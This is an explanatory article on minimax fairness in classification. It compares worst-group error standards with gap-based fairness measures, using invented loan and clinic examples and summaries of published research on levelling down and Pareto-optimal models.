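# Minimax fairness in classification: judging a model by its worst-off group

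## What is a worst-group standard, and how does it differ from a gap?

Minimax fairness is a standard for judging a classifier, a model that sorts cases into categories, by how well it serves the group it serves worst. A group is a set of people who share an attribute such as sex, race or age band, or a combination of them. Under this standard, the fairer of two classifiers is the one with the lower highest group error; "minimax" is short for minimising a maximum. Most fairness measures in machine learning instead compare groups with each other, with zero difference as the ideal. Lenders, hospitals and courts use classifiers for loans, diagnoses and bail. These classifiers usually err more often on some groups than on others, so the choice of measure can determine which one an institution adopts.

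### Four outcomes and the rates built from them

A yes/no classifier can be right in two ways and wrong in two ways. Suppose a bank uses one to approve or refuse loans, where "positive" means an applicant who would repay. The invented counts below cover 1,000 applicants from group A and 500 from group B.

| Outcome | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay, approved (true positive) | 540 | 140 |
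| Would repay, refused (false negative) | 60 | 60 |
| Would default, approved (false positive) | 80 | 30 |
| Would default, refused (true negative) | 320 | 270 |

In this example, the bank knows whether each refused applicant would have repaid. A real bank could not observe this, so it could not fill in the two "refused" rows.

The base rate is the share of a group whose true label is positive. It is 60% in group A (600 of 1,000) and 40% in group B (200 of 500). It depends only on the applicants, not on the classifier.

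The true-positive rate (TPR) is the classifier's approval rate among applicants who would repay. It is 90% in group A (540 of 600) and 70% in group B (140 of 200). The false-negative rate is one minus the TPR, so the bank turns away 10% of group A's applicants who would repay and 30% of group B's. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the approval rate among applicants who would default. It is 20% in group A (80 of 400) and 10% in group B (30 of 300).

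Accuracy is the share of all decisions that are right, 860 of 1,000 in group A (86%) and 410 of 500 in group B (82%). The group errors are therefore 14% and 18%. Accuracy mixes the other two rates in proportions that the base rate sets:

accuracy = base rate × TPR + (1 − base rate) × (1 − FPR)

For group B that is 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.82. So two groups with identical TPRs and FPRs can differ in accuracy if their base rates differ. Many papers measure group error by average loss instead of the share of predictions that are wrong. A loss is a numerical penalty on each prediction, usually larger when the model was confident and mistaken, and its average over a group is often called "risk".

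### Gap measures

A gap measure takes one of these rates, computes it for each group and subtracts.

| Measure | What should be zero | In the loan example |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | approval rate of A − approval rate of B | 62% − 34% = 28 points |
| Equal opportunity | TPR of A − TPR of B | 90% − 70% = 20 points |
| Equalized odds | the TPR difference and the FPR difference, both | 20 points and 10 points |
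| Equal error | error of A − error of B | 14% − 18%, a gap of 4 points |

Demographic parity compares approval rates across groups and ignores the true labels. A perfect classifier can therefore fail it, as Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) pointed out in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*. If 60% of group A and 40% of group B would repay, a bank that approved exactly those people would have a gap of 20 points. They proposed replacing demographic parity with equalized odds, which a perfect classifier always passes because its TPR is 100% and its FPR is zero in every group. They also proposed equal opportunity, which requires only the TPRs to be equal. People who would repay must have the same chance of a loan in every group, but approval rates for people who would default can differ.

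*A Moral Framework for Understanding of Fair ML through Economic Models* (2018) calls equal error "equality of accuracy". Another measure, predictive parity, compares the share of approved applicants who repay, here 87% in group A and 82% in group B. The review *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning* (2026) lists predictive parity, demographic parity, equal opportunity and equalized odds as the most widely used group measures.

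With three or more groups, the gap is usually the highest value minus the lowest. *Common fairness metrics*, a guide to the open-source model-checking toolkit Fairlearn, follows this convention. Equalized odds involves two gaps, and Fairlearn's function returns the larger, which would be 20 points for the bank. Some measures instead divide the lowest value by the highest, so the ideal is one.

### The worst group's own level

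Minimax fairness drops the subtraction. Diana, Gill and colleagues (2021), in *Minimax Group Fairness*, write the rule in one line:

h* = argmin over h of ( max over k of error_k(h) )

We evaluate it from the inside out. For each available classifier h, we compute the error on every group k and keep only the largest. We then pick the h whose largest error is smallest. Suppose the bank can choose among X, the classifier in the table, and two alternatives, Y and Z.

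| Classifier | Error, group A | Error, group B | Error over all 1,500 | Highest group error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 14% | 18% | 15.3% | 18% |
| Y | 10% | 24% | 14.7% | 24% |
| Z | 17% | 16% | 16.7% | 17% |

Ordinary training minimises average error over all the data, so it would favour Y, because group A has twice as many applicants and Y does well on them. The minimax rule picks Z. The worst-off group is A under Z, but B under X and Y. The rule compares models by the error of whichever group has the highest error under each one, rather than protecting a disadvantaged group named in advance.

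For two groups, both standards can be written in terms of U1 and U0, which Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) use in *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* for the average cost that a decision rule imposes on each group. The gap is |U1 − U0|, which they call egalitarian. The worst-group measure is max{U1, U0}, which they call Rawlsian after the philosopher John Rawls. The worst-group objective also appears under other names. For example, group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO) is a training method that aims to minimise the highest group loss.

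For a rate where higher is better, such as the TPR, the best classifier is the one whose lowest group rate is highest. For the FPR, where lower is better, it is the one whose highest group rate is lowest. The bank's classifier X has its lowest TPR in group B (70%) and its highest FPR in group A (20%), so which group is worst off depends on the rate. *Worst-Group Equalized Odds Regularization for Multi-Attribute Fair Medical Image Classification* (2026) handles this by tracking two groups. In each small batch of training images, the method finds the group whose sick patients get the lowest average predicted probability of disease, where missed diagnoses are most likely, and the group whose healthy patients get the highest, where false alarms are most likely. Despite the "equalized odds" in the title, this search looks for the worst level of each rate, not the gap between groups.

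Optimising either rate alone can produce a useless classifier. As Diana and colleagues note, a classifier that refuses everyone has an FPR of zero in every group. Approving everyone likewise gives every group a TPR of 100%. So for these rates they set a ceiling that no group may exceed and minimise overall error within that limit. They tried this on arrest records from Broward County, Florida, where the model predicts whether a person will reoffend within two years. The classifier with the lowest overall error had an FPR of about 37% in the group where it was highest. With a ceiling of 5%, overall error was 39%, and with a ceiling of zero it rose to 44%. A ceiling can also be set on group error, which sets a minimum accuracy for every group.

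A gap measure has a known target of zero. The lowest worst-group error that can be achieved depends on the data and the available classifiers, and in practice nobody knows what it is. *Improving the Fairness of Chest X-ray Classifiers* (2022) therefore uses minimax fairness only as a relative standard. One model can perform better than another on its worst-off group, but a model cannot be certified as fair based on any particular score.

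### A worst gap is still a gap

Both kinds of measure can have "worst-case" in their names. *Characterizing Intersectional Group Fairness with Worst-Case Comparisons* (Ghosh, Genuit and Reagan, 2021) proposes a measure meant to work for many small groups, such as every combination of race and sex. This "worst case disparity" is the lowest value of a rate across all the groups divided by the highest. In a model that predicts who passes the bar exam, the false-negative rate ranged from 0.24% for Asian women to 6.5% for Black men, a ratio of about 0.04. Equal rates would give a ratio of 1.

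That ratio is a gap measure. If the model's false-negative rate were ten times as high for every group, the rate for Black men would rise from 6.5% to 65%, but the ratio would stay the same. The ratio does show that another group's rate is about 27 times lower, which the worst group's rate alone does not. A reader who sees only "worst case" in a results table cannot tell which of the two measures it refers to.

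The literature on combined groups has blurred the distinction between worst-group standards and gaps. *A Survey on Intersectional Fairness in Machine Learning* (Gohar and Cheng, 2023) introduces "max-min fairness" as raising the utility of the worst-off group, which is a worst-group standard, but then measures it with the ratio from Ghosh and colleagues. *Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization* (2026) still describes max-min fairness as a ratio between the highest and lowest groups. It is therefore safer to classify a measure by its formula than by its name. A measure that is one group's rate is a level, while one calculated from two groups' rates is a gap, no matter which two groups are compared.

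Fairlearn's software has separate functions for the gap and the worst-group value. The worked example in its guide *Performing a Fairness Assessment* has 18 people in three groups, with true positive rates of 50%, 60% and 40%. One function returns the difference between the highest and lowest rates, 20 percentage points, and another returns the minimum, 40%. The guide recommends also reporting the worst performance when the goal is a minimum quality of service for everybody, for example in speech recognition.

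### Pareto dominance

Some pairs of classifiers can be ranked without either standard. A classifier with errors of 14% on group A and 18% on group B Pareto-dominates one with errors of 17% and 18%, because it is better for group A and no worse for group B. *Maximin Relative Improvement* (Han, Banerjee and Sun, 2026) gives the general definition that one classifier dominates another if its error is no higher for any group and lower for at least one. A classifier is Pareto-optimal if no available classifier dominates it. If X, Y and Z above are the bank's only options, all three are Pareto-optimal, since moving from any of them to another makes one of the groups worse off.

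Both classifiers in the dominated pair have a highest group error of 18%, so they tie under the bare minimax rule. The equal-error gap favours the dominated one, so the two standards can rank classifiers differently. Such ties matter more as the number of groups grows, because the minimax rule uses only the highest group error. Diana and colleagues break them by choosing the minimax classifier with the lowest overall error. *Lexicographically Fair Learning* (2021) instead minimises the second-highest group error among the minimax classifiers, then the third, and so on.

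The two tie-breaks can give different results. Suppose there are three groups of equal size, and one model has errors of 18%, 14% and 9% while another has errors of 18%, 12% and 13%. The first model has the lower average error (13.7% against 14.3%), but the second has the lower second-highest error (13% against 14%).

### Where the standard came from

Martinez, Bertran and Sapiro (2020), in *Minimax Pareto Fairness*, proposed the worst-group standard for classification under that name. They considered only Pareto-optimal classifiers, those for which no alternative does better on one group without doing worse on another, and chose the one with the lowest error on its worst-off group. Group DRO had used the minimax objective in 2019, and researchers in scheduling and fair division had long worked on minimax problems. The 2020 paper was prompted by a difficulty with equal error. Earlier work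 had found that labels can be noisier, and so harder to predict, in one group than in another. No classifier can then equalise the errors without doing worse than it could on the easier group, and Martinez and colleagues called such a loss "unnecessary harm" when the other group gains nothing from it. They were especially concerned with medicine, and they assumed that the training labels were free of discrimination. They also showed how to adjust their classifier afterwards to remove the gap between groups, but left that choice to policymakers.

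A year later, Diana and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania and Amazon stated the idea in the plain form given above, added the ceiling, and extended it to overlapping groups, so that one person can count under both race and sex. Their main example was a model that predicts which children are at risk of harm at home. Most or all of the families in such data are disadvantaged, so a higher error rate for one group cannot be justified as redistribution from people who are better off.

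## When do the two standards rank the same classifiers differently?

Ranking classifiers by the gap between groups can give exactly the opposite order from ranking them by how well they perform for the worst-off group. Suppose a clinic is choosing among three models that flag patients for treatment. The false-positive rate is the same for every model and group, so the models differ only in how many sick patients they catch. The last two columns show how many sick patients each model misses per 1,000 in each group.

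| Model | TPR, group A | TPR, group B | Gap | Lowest TPR | Missed in A | Missed in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 80% | 10 points | 80% | 100 | 200 |
| 2 | 74% | 74% | 0 points | 74% | 260 | 260 |
| 3 | 97% | 82% | 15 points | 82% | 30 | 180 |

From best to worst, the models rank 2, 1, 3 by the gap and 3, 1, 2 by the lowest TPR. A clinic that replaced model 3 with model 2 would close a 15-point gap, but of every 1,000 sick patients in each group, it would miss 230 more in group A and 80 more in group B. Neither group would get fewer false alarms. Model 3 Pareto-dominates model 1, which dominates model 2, so ranking by the gap puts the dominated model higher in every pair.

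With two groups, the higher error is the average of the two errors plus half the gap:

max(e_A, e_B) = (e_A + e_B) / 2 + |e_A − e_B| / 2

So narrowing the gap helps the worst-off group unless the average error rises by more than half the reduction in the gap. From model 3 to model 2, the gap in false-negative rates falls by 15 points, which alone would lower the higher rate by 7.5 points. But the average rises by 15.5 points, from 10.5% to 26%, so the higher rate rises by 8 points, from 18% to 26%.

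The minimax rule can also tie models that perform very differently. A model with TPRs of 99% in group A and 82% in the other group ties with one whose TPRs are 83% and 82%, although the first misses 10 sick patients per 1,000 in group A and the second misses 170. Ranking by the gap does separate them, but it favours the second model, whose gap is 1 point, over the first, whose gap is 17.

### Equal errors are never better than the minimax optimum

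A short proof settles the comparison when the gap is exactly zero. Let E be a classifier with error c on every group. Let M be the minimax classifier from a model class that includes E, and let m be M's highest group error.

1. All of E's group errors are c, so its highest group error is c.
2. M has the lowest highest group error in the class, and E is in the class, so m ≤ c.
3. No group's error under M is above m, so no group's error under M is above c.

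M is therefore at least as good as E for every group. Martinez and colleagues proved this in their 2020 paper, and Diana and colleagues made it a central argument for the minimax standard. They add that one way to build the best equal-error classifier is to find the minimax classifier and then raise the error of every group below the maximum. If there is any such group, requiring equal errors makes that group worse off without benefiting any other.

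The proof works only if E and M come from the same class of models. Suppose E applies a different cut-off score to each group, while M cannot use group membership. Then E was not a candidate when M was chosen, so step 2 fails. This happens in practice because the equalized-odds method of Hardt and colleagues uses group membership when it makes a decision, and many minimax methods do not.

The comparison also has to use the same error measure throughout. If the bank approved everyone, the TPRs would be equal at 100%, but the decisions would be wrong for 40% of group A and 60% of group B. A classifier chosen to minimise the highest share of wrong decisions in any group would probably have lower TPRs. This would not contradict the proof.

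Finally, M has to be the true optimum, which training may not find. Diana and colleagues note that no efficient algorithm is known for directly minimising the share of wrong predictions, so they used heuristics in their classification experiments. The guarantee weakens gradually, so if M's highest error is within one point of the optimum, M can be at most one point worse than E for any group. Sampling adds more error, since a model that is optimal on the training data may not be optimal for new people.

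### When narrowing the gap harms both groups

The proof shows that no classifier with equal group errors can have a lower maximum error than the minimax optimum, but such a classifier can itself be minimax. This happens whenever it is Pareto-optimal, because any classifier with a lower maximum error would be better for every group. The two standards therefore disagree about an equal-error classifier only when it is not Pareto-optimal.

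Liang, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithm Design*, worked out when the two standards rank classifiers differently in the case of two groups. They asked which pairs of group errors could be best for someone who cares about both accuracy and the gap. A pair is ruled out if another achievable pair has errors and a gap that are no larger, and at least one of the three is smaller. Which pairs remain depends on a property of the inputs, the information the classifier receives about each person.

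Inputs are "group-balanced" if each group has a lower error than the other under the classifier that is best for it. They are "group-skewed" if the same group has the lower error under both groups' best classifiers. With balanced inputs, a proposal that raises both errors to narrow the gap is never worth adopting, because some other classifier does at least as well on each group's error and on the gap. With skewed inputs, narrowing the gap beyond some point can require raising one or both groups' errors and lowering neither. In the version published in the *Journal of Political Economy* in 2026, Liang and colleagues conclude that lowering accuracy for both groups to increase fairness is justified if and only if the inputs are skewed. "Justified" here means only that somebody who puts enough weight on the gap would choose it.

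One of their examples shows how much closing the gap can raise both groups' errors. The only input is a yes/no score, and half of each group is truly positive. The score matches the true label for 75% of group A and two-thirds of group B. Following the score minimizes both groups' errors, at 25% for A and 33.3% for B. With no other input, a classifier can narrow the gap only by following the score less closely. The gap reaches zero when the decisions don't depend on the score at all, and both errors are then 50%. The gap measure ranks this classifier above the one that follows the score, while the minimax rule ranks it below.

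The result changes if the classifier can also use group membership. It can then follow the score for everyone in group B and make deliberate mistakes in group A until both errors are 33.3%. The highest group error is 33.3% with or without those mistakes, so the two policies tie under the minimax rule. Liang and colleagues prove that this holds generally when the inputs reveal the group: every error pair that passes their test gives the worse-off group the lowest error it could have. Equalizing the errors then doesn't harm the worse-off group, but it is levelling down, because it raises the better-off group's error without helping anyone.

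Inputs tend to be skewed when they are more informative about one group. Liang and colleagues give the example of medical records that are more accurate for high-income patients than for low-income ones. For balanced inputs, they imagine a lender that looks at how often borrowers change address. Frequent moves might be a good sign among high earners, who move for better jobs, and a bad sign among low earners, who move because of evictions, so a rule that suits one group fails the other. They also checked two healthcare datasets and found one skewed and one balanced, although the balanced one was borderline.

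Martinez and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by splitting each group's average loss into irreducible error, which no classifier could avoid with the given features and labels, and a second part that measures how far the classifier's predictions are from the best predictions for that group. If the features predict group membership almost perfectly, a single classifier can bring the second part close to zero for every group at once. Any remaining gap between groups is then a difference in irreducible error, and closing it with the same features unnecessarily harms the group with the lower error.

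Training with a limit on the gap can also run into this problem. Hu and Chen (2019), in *Fair Classification and Social Welfare*, studied support vector machines, which separate two classes with a boundary that leaves as wide a margin as possible. They capped the gap, tightened the cap and counted how many people in each group received the favourable label. They proved that whenever the cap affects the result, some way of tightening it leaves neither group with more favourable labels. In some cases both groups end up with fewer. They demonstrated this on the Adult dataset, census records widely used to test income prediction. Always preferring the smaller gap therefore violates the Pareto principle, which says that an option that is better for everyone should win. The result does not show that either group's error rate went up, because the count treats every favourable label as a gain, even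 a loan to somebody who will default.

### Two groups and three

In all the reversals so far, one classifier is worse than the other for one or both groups and better for neither. If we discard these dominated classifiers, the two standards agree much more often. For example, the bank's classifiers Z, X and Y have gaps of 1, 4 and 14 points, and the minimax rule ranks them in the same order.

Martinez and colleagues state that for two groups the two criteria are identical among Pareto-optimal classifiers. This is easiest to see when group B has the higher error under both classifiers being compared. Since neither classifier dominates the other, the one with the lower error for B must have the higher error for A. That classifier has the lower maximum error, because the maximum is B's error, and it also has the smaller gap, because the two groups' errors are closer together.

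The two standards can rank two Pareto-optimal classifiers differently if the classifiers have different worst-off groups. Suppose one classifier has errors of 5% on group A and 30% on group B, and another has 31% and 25%. Neither dominates the other. The second has the smaller gap between groups, 6 points against 25, but the first is better under the minimax rule because its worst-group error is 30% rather than 31%.

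It does hold for the best available choice if an institution can mix classifiers by assigning people to them at random. Using the second classifier for about 81% of people and the first for the rest gives both groups an expected error of about 26%. That mixture has no gap, and every other mixture of the two has a higher worst-group error. In general, mixing makes the Pareto-optimal error pairs form an unbroken line. If the line includes a point where the errors are equal, both standards choose it. Otherwise, the same group is worst off at every point on the line, and the argument for a fixed worst-off group applies.

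With three groups, the standards can disagree even among Pareto-optimal classifiers that can be mixed.

| Classifier | Error, group A | Error, group B | Error, group C | Gap | Highest group error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 10% | 25% | 30% | 20 points | 30% |
| Q | 18% | 20% | 32% | 14 points | 32% |

The gap favours classifier Q, while the minimax rule favours P. Q has higher error than P for groups A and C but lower error for group B, so neither classifier dominates the other. The usual gap compares only the highest and lowest group errors, so it can shrink while both rise. Q remains Pareto-optimal because of its lower error for group B, which neither standard uses in its calculation. Mixing the two classifiers does not resolve the disagreement, since each step from P towards Q narrows the gap but raises group C's error.

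With 1,000 people in each group, moving from P to Q adds 80 errors in A and 20 in C, and removes 50 in B. This is not levelling down, because B benefits, and someone might defend Q for B's sake. But Q would still have the smaller gap if B's error stayed at 25% and nobody benefited.

### Breaking ties below the worst-off group

Three classifiers with the same highest error show how refinements of the minimax rule can lead to different choices.

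| Classifier | Error, group A | Error, group B | Error, group C | Average | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R | 30% | 25% | 10% | 21.7% | 20 points |
| S | 30% | 20% | 19% | 23.0% | 11 points |
| T | 30% | 20% | 24% | 24.7% | 10 points |

Minimax Pareto fairness allows only Pareto-optimal classifiers. This rules out T, because S is 5 points better for group C and equal for the other two groups. It also breaks the clinic's tie in favor of the classifier with TPRs of 99% and 82% over the one with 83% and 82%. It doesn't settle the choice between R and S, because R is better for C and S is better for B. Diana and colleagues break ties by lowest average error, which favors R if the groups are the same size. Minimizing the gap would have selected T, the only dominated classifier in the table.

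*Lexicographically Fair Learning* defines its own rule, lexicographic fairness, step by step, starting from H₀, the whole class of models:

γ_j = the smallest j-th highest group error of any classifier in H_(j−1)

H_j = the classifiers in H_(j−1) that achieve γ_j

At j = 1 this is ordinary minimax fairness, and R, S and T all remain. At j = 2 the second-highest errors are 25% for R, 20% for S and 24% for T, so only S remains. The rule compares errors by rank, regardless of which group has them; the second-highest error belongs to group B under R and to group C under T. A lexicographically fair classifier is always Pareto-optimal. If another classifier dominated it, that classifier's errors, sorted from highest to lowest, would be at least as low at every rank and lower at some rank, so the rule would have selected that classifier instead.

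In *Rawlsian Fair Adaptation of Deep Learning Classifiers*, Shah, Gupta and colleagues connect the lexicographic rule to two principles, Pareto efficiency and what they call "least difference". Least difference accepts an inequality if reducing it would harm another group or would not help the worst-off. Equal-error classifiers satisfy least difference because they have no inequality, but they may not be efficient. The classifier with the lowest average error is efficient but can violate least difference. Shah and colleagues cite results showing that, under reasonable assumptions, only the lexicographic rule satisfies both principles. These results come from social choice theory, the study of how to combine individual interests into a collective decision.

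The lexicographic rule is sensitive to tiny misjudgements of the largest group error. In an example from *Lexicographically Fair Learning*, one classifier has errors of 50%, 50% and 0% on three groups, and another has errors of slightly over 50% (say 50.2%), 0% and 50%. The exact rule selects the first classifier, because 50% is the lowest possible maximum. But if we misjudge that minimum by 0.1 points and accept a maximum of 50.1%, an even mixture of the two classifiers becomes acceptable, with errors of 50.1%, 25% and 25%. Real data always involve misjudgements of this size, so the paper replaces the exact definition with one that tolerates small errors at each rank.

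The example also shows how strict the plain minimax rule is, since it raises the second group's error from 25% to 50% to lower the first group's by 0.1 percentage points. Diana and colleagues' version with a ceiling can be less strict, because raising the ceiling slightly above the minimum lets the other groups' errors count.

Some researchers use the gap only after checking for harm. *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (2026) starts with models from ordinary training and picks as a reference the one whose two group accuracies are closest to an ideal point. It then compares the other models with that one, group by group. Models that are worse than the reference for every group are undesirable however small their gap, and a smaller gap counts in a model's favour only if the model meets the no-harm criteria. With model 1 as the reference, the clinic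 would reject model 2.

### With many groups, there is more than one gap

With two groups, the gap in a given rate is a single number, but ten groups have 45 pairwise gaps, which someone must choose how to summarise. *Beyond Base Metric* (Monnier, George and colleagues, 2026) compares ways of summarising gaps and shows that "the gap ranking" is not well defined when there are more than two groups. It leaves out absolute levels, so its results do not test gaps against the minimax standard.

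Monnier and colleagues began with invented sets of true positive rates (TPRs) for four subgroups. Four of these sets had a lowest TPR of 10% and a highest of 90%, and differed in between. In one, three subgroups had the same TPR and the fourth was far from it. In another, the TPRs were spread out, with no two alike. The most common summary, the largest pairwise gap, is 80 points for all four sets, so it ties them. The minimax rule would also tie them, since the lowest TPR is always 10%. They then ranked the sets with four other summaries and got four different orders. For every pair of sets, at least two summaries disagreed about which ranked higher.

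This can happen with TPRs of 10%, 90%, 90% and 90% in one set and 10%, 40%, 60% and 90% in another. If we count the pairs that differ, the first set looks fairer, because only three of its six pairs differ, while all six do in the second. If we instead square the gaps before adding them, which gives large gaps more weight, the second set looks fairer, because it has only one 80-point gap and the first has three.

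A classifier with group TPRs of 10%, 90%, 90% and 90% serves one group badly, while one with TPRs of 90%, 10%, 10% and 10% serves three badly. Any summary of pairwise gaps scores them the same, because the six gaps have the same sizes in both. The plain minimax rule also ties them, since the lowest TPR is 10% in both. The lexicographic rule ranks the first higher because its second-lowest TPR is 90% rather than 10%.

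The same disagreement appeared with trained models. Monnier and colleagues trained seven models on the Adult data with standard methods, such as decision trees and random forests, and measured the TPR in ten subgroups defined by sex and race. Each model was the fairest under at least one summary. A support vector machine ranked first by the largest pairwise gap and last by every measure that counted gaps above a threshold. An institution choosing a model, or deciding when to stop correcting it, could reach opposite conclusions depending on which summary it used.

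To test how the number of subgroups affects agreement between summaries, they drew 1,000 random sets of TPRs for four subgroups and another 1,000 for eight, then ranked the sets in each batch by several summaries. They measured agreement with Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings are identical and 0 if they agree on half of all pairs. The correlations ranged from 0.73 to 0.87 for four subgroups and from 0.49 to 0.79 for eight. At 0.49, two summaries disagree about the order of roughly one pair in four. Agreement generally kept falling as the number of subgroups rose to 20. The summaries might agree more or less on real models, whose errors in different subgroups are usually related.

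## Does closing a gap help the worst-off group in practice?

Closing a gap sometimes helps the worst-off group. When researchers train classifiers to narrow a gap, the worse-off group may gain while the other loses, both groups may gain, or both may lose. Both have usually lost with image classifiers, but with tabular data, such as credit or income records, the worse-off group's true positive rate has often risen while the better-off group's has fallen.

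### Why adding errors is often the cheapest way to equality

If the irreducible error is 5% in group A and 15% in group B, a model using the same features can close the gap completely only by raising group A's error to at least 15%.

Even when a classifier could serve group B better, closing the gap by making it worse for group A may reduce accuracy less. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, trace this to how developers choose models. Most gap measures require groups to score equally but don't set how high the score should be, so developers look for the most accurate classifier among those that are equal enough. Accuracy falls least when the labels that change are those of people about whom the classifier is least sure.

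For example, suppose a clinic wants equal TPRs, and group B's TPR is lower than group A's. If a patient in B has a probability p of being sick, changing their label from "healthy" to "sick" adds 1 − 2p expected errors and catches p expected sick patients. This adds (1 − 2p)/p errors per extra sick patient caught, which is about 0.2 when p is 45% but 3 when p is 20%. After the classifier has relabelled the borderline patients in B, each further sick patient caught there adds many more errors. In A, changing the label of a patient with a 55% probability of being sick from "sick" to "healthy" adds only about 0.2 errors per sick patient missed. If both groups have the same number of sick patients, missing one more in A narrows the gap as much as catching one more in B. The most accurate way to equalise the TPRs is therefore to raise B's part of the way and lower A's to match.

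Equalized odds is more restrictive. It requires the same TPR and FPR in every group, so these rates can be no better than those achievable in the group that is hardest to classify. *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025) examined a method that meets this requirement by adjusting cut-off scores, and found that accuracy fell by a similar amount in every group.

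Large neural networks run into a different problem, which Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues (2022), in *Leveling Down in Computer Vision*, explain by splitting each group's error into three parts. Noise (N) comes from inconsistent labels, bias (B) from the model's systematic failure to fit the data, and variance (V) from the extra mistakes it makes on new data. The gap in error between groups A and B is then:

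gap = |(N_A + B_A + V_A) − (N_B + B_B + V_B)|

Most image datasets have one label per image, so N is zero by construction. A large network can fit almost every training image, so B is close to zero too. The remaining term is |V_A − V_B|, which appears only on new images. A penalty on the training gap has almost nothing to correct, because the model makes hardly any training errors in either group.

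Such penalties can still narrow the gap on new images by making the model worse overall. A classifier that guesses at random has the same TPR and FPR in every group, so making the model's predictions more like random guesses also brings the groups' rates closer together. Zietlow and colleagues suggest that some penalties do this by adding noise to the training updates, though they did not test that explanation directly.

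### How much of the harm comes from the standard itself?

Diana and colleagues compared their minimax algorithm with an existing equal-error algorithm on Broward County arrest records for 4,904 people. Both algorithms had to protect race groups and sex groups at the same time.

| Algorithm | Lowest group error | Highest group error |
|---|---|---|
| Minimax | about 29.5% | about 32.5% |
| Equal error | about 38% | about 39% |

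Every group had higher error under the equal-error algorithm than under minimax, including the group with the highest minimax error. These errors show how well each algorithm fit the training data, not how well it would predict for new defendants.

Equality alone does not explain errors that high. In principle, adding errors to the minimax classifier's lower-error groups would have equalised the errors at about 32.5%. This would have raised the best-served group's error by 3 points and left the worst-off group's unchanged. The further rise of about 6 points, which affected every group, came from the method and the models it could choose from. Diana and colleagues write that the only way to equalise the errors was to make the model worse for everyone. That may be true of the linear models in their experiment, but not of classifiers in general.

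Part of the difficulty is technical. Both algorithms give people weights and repeatedly retrain the model. To raise a group's error on purpose, the equal-error algorithm needs negative weights, which reward the model for making mistakes. Logistic regression, a standard training method, becomes unreliable with negative weights, so Diana and colleagues used a substitute that handles them. They used it for both algorithms to keep the comparison direct, although the minimax algorithm never needs negative weights and could have used logistic regression.

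A second experiment came closer to isolating the effect of requiring equal errors. The task was to predict hourly bicycle rentals in Seoul, with the four seasons as groups. Linear regression can be solved exactly as long as no weight is negative, and on this dataset the equal-error algorithm happened not to use any negative weights. Compared with the minimax solution, it only levelled down, raising the errors for winter and autumn to the level of the worst-off group and leaving the other errors, including the worst-off group's, unchanged.

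*Fairness-informed Pareto Optimization* (2026) argues that, as with COMPAS, training with a gap constraint or penalty often produces a model that could serve one group better without harming any other. It proposes considering only Pareto-optimal models and choosing the one that scores best on a given fairness measure. On real datasets, this improved the chosen measure compared with existing methods, and the models stayed Pareto-optimal. Developers can therefore keep using gap measures and avoid some of the harm, but with three or more groups the chosen model may still not be the best one for the worst-off group.

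### Image classifiers: equality through general decline

Zietlow and colleagues tested fairness methods on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs labelled with attributes such as "eyeglasses". The groups were people labelled male and everyone else. The methods included gap penalties, oversampling, synthetic images and adversarial training, in which a second model predicts a person's group and the classifier learns to make that prediction harder. The researchers compared each method with ordinary training using the same code and averaged the results over 13 attributes. All the existing methods lowered accuracy in both groups, and all but one lowered the true positive rate.

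Only g-SMOTE, the paper's own method, raised the worse-off group's accuracy. It uses an image generator to blend similar photographs into new training examples. With two groups and 10,000 original images, the lowest group accuracy, averaged over 32 attributes, rose from 85.7% to 85.9%. But the gap in true positive rate (TPR) widened from 23.2 to 24.7 points, so a developer who looked only at the gap would have rejected the method. However, in the 13-attribute comparison, g-SMOTE lowered TPRs while raising accuracy.

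A larger gain came from splitting people into four groups by sex and by whether they had the attribute, then generating extra images for whichever group was doing worst. With 160,000 images, the lowest group accuracy rose from 61.7% to 68.1%. Because the method worked on the worst group directly, the TPR gap between the sexes also narrowed, from 22.0 to 12.3 points. Overall accuracy fell from 87.4% to 85.8%.

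The evidence from medical images is similar. *Improving the Fairness of Chest X-ray Classifiers* tested three methods that aim for equalized odds, gradually strengthening their penalties, on models that predicted whether an X-ray showed no disease. No penalty improved any group's performance, except that some TPRs rose, but so did false positives. With strong penalties, the gaps in TPR and FPR went to zero, but in every group the models became much worse at ranking positive cases above negative ones, and their predicted probabilities became less reliable.

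### Tabular data: one group's TPR rises and the other's falls

Mittelstadt and colleagues ran example code from two popular fairness toolkits, Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360. With Fairlearn, they trained decision trees on the Adult census data and equalised three rates in separate runs: the approval rate, the TPR and the true-negative rate (one minus the FPR). They raised the maximum tree depth from 4 to 10 so the models could treat the groups differently. In each run, the lower rate rose and the higher rate fell. An IBM example that gives training records different weights had the same result.

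They call this levelling down, but it doesn't fit the narrower meaning used here, because one group's rate improved. They leave open whether the better-off group's loss was necessary. Developers usually report only the gap, which makes this impossible to tell. The problem extends beyond toolkits. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025) found that Meta could meet its gap-based compliance targets by levelling down.

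Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Software Fairness Dilemma*, measured how often each outcome occurs. They applied eight fairness methods to 32 tasks built from five datasets, including Adult, German credit records and the Broward County arrests. They ran each method on each task 20 times and counted only statistically significant changes. "Positive" always meant the favourable outcome, such as good credit. Before any method was applied, the disadvantaged group had the lower average TPR.

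| Rate | Rose | No clear change | Fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPR, disadvantaged group | 142 | 103 | 11 |
| TPR, privileged group | 19 | 107 | 130 |
| FPR, disadvantaged group | 156 | 93 | 7 |
| FPR, privileged group | 17 | 122 | 117 |

The disadvantaged group's true positive rate (TPR) rose in 55% of the 256 cases and fell in 4%. For example, reweighting the training data raised that group's average TPR from 60.5% to 66.1% and lowered the privileged group's from 70.4% to 64.6%. With four groups formed by combining two attributes, such as sex and race, the least privileged group's TPR rose in 43 of 84 cases and fell in 4.

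Chen and colleagues point out that their models still had an average training error of 9%, which may explain why these methods helped when those for images did not. Training could shift mistakes between groups, and the same shifts appeared on new data. This fits the explanation Zietlow and colleagues gave for large networks.

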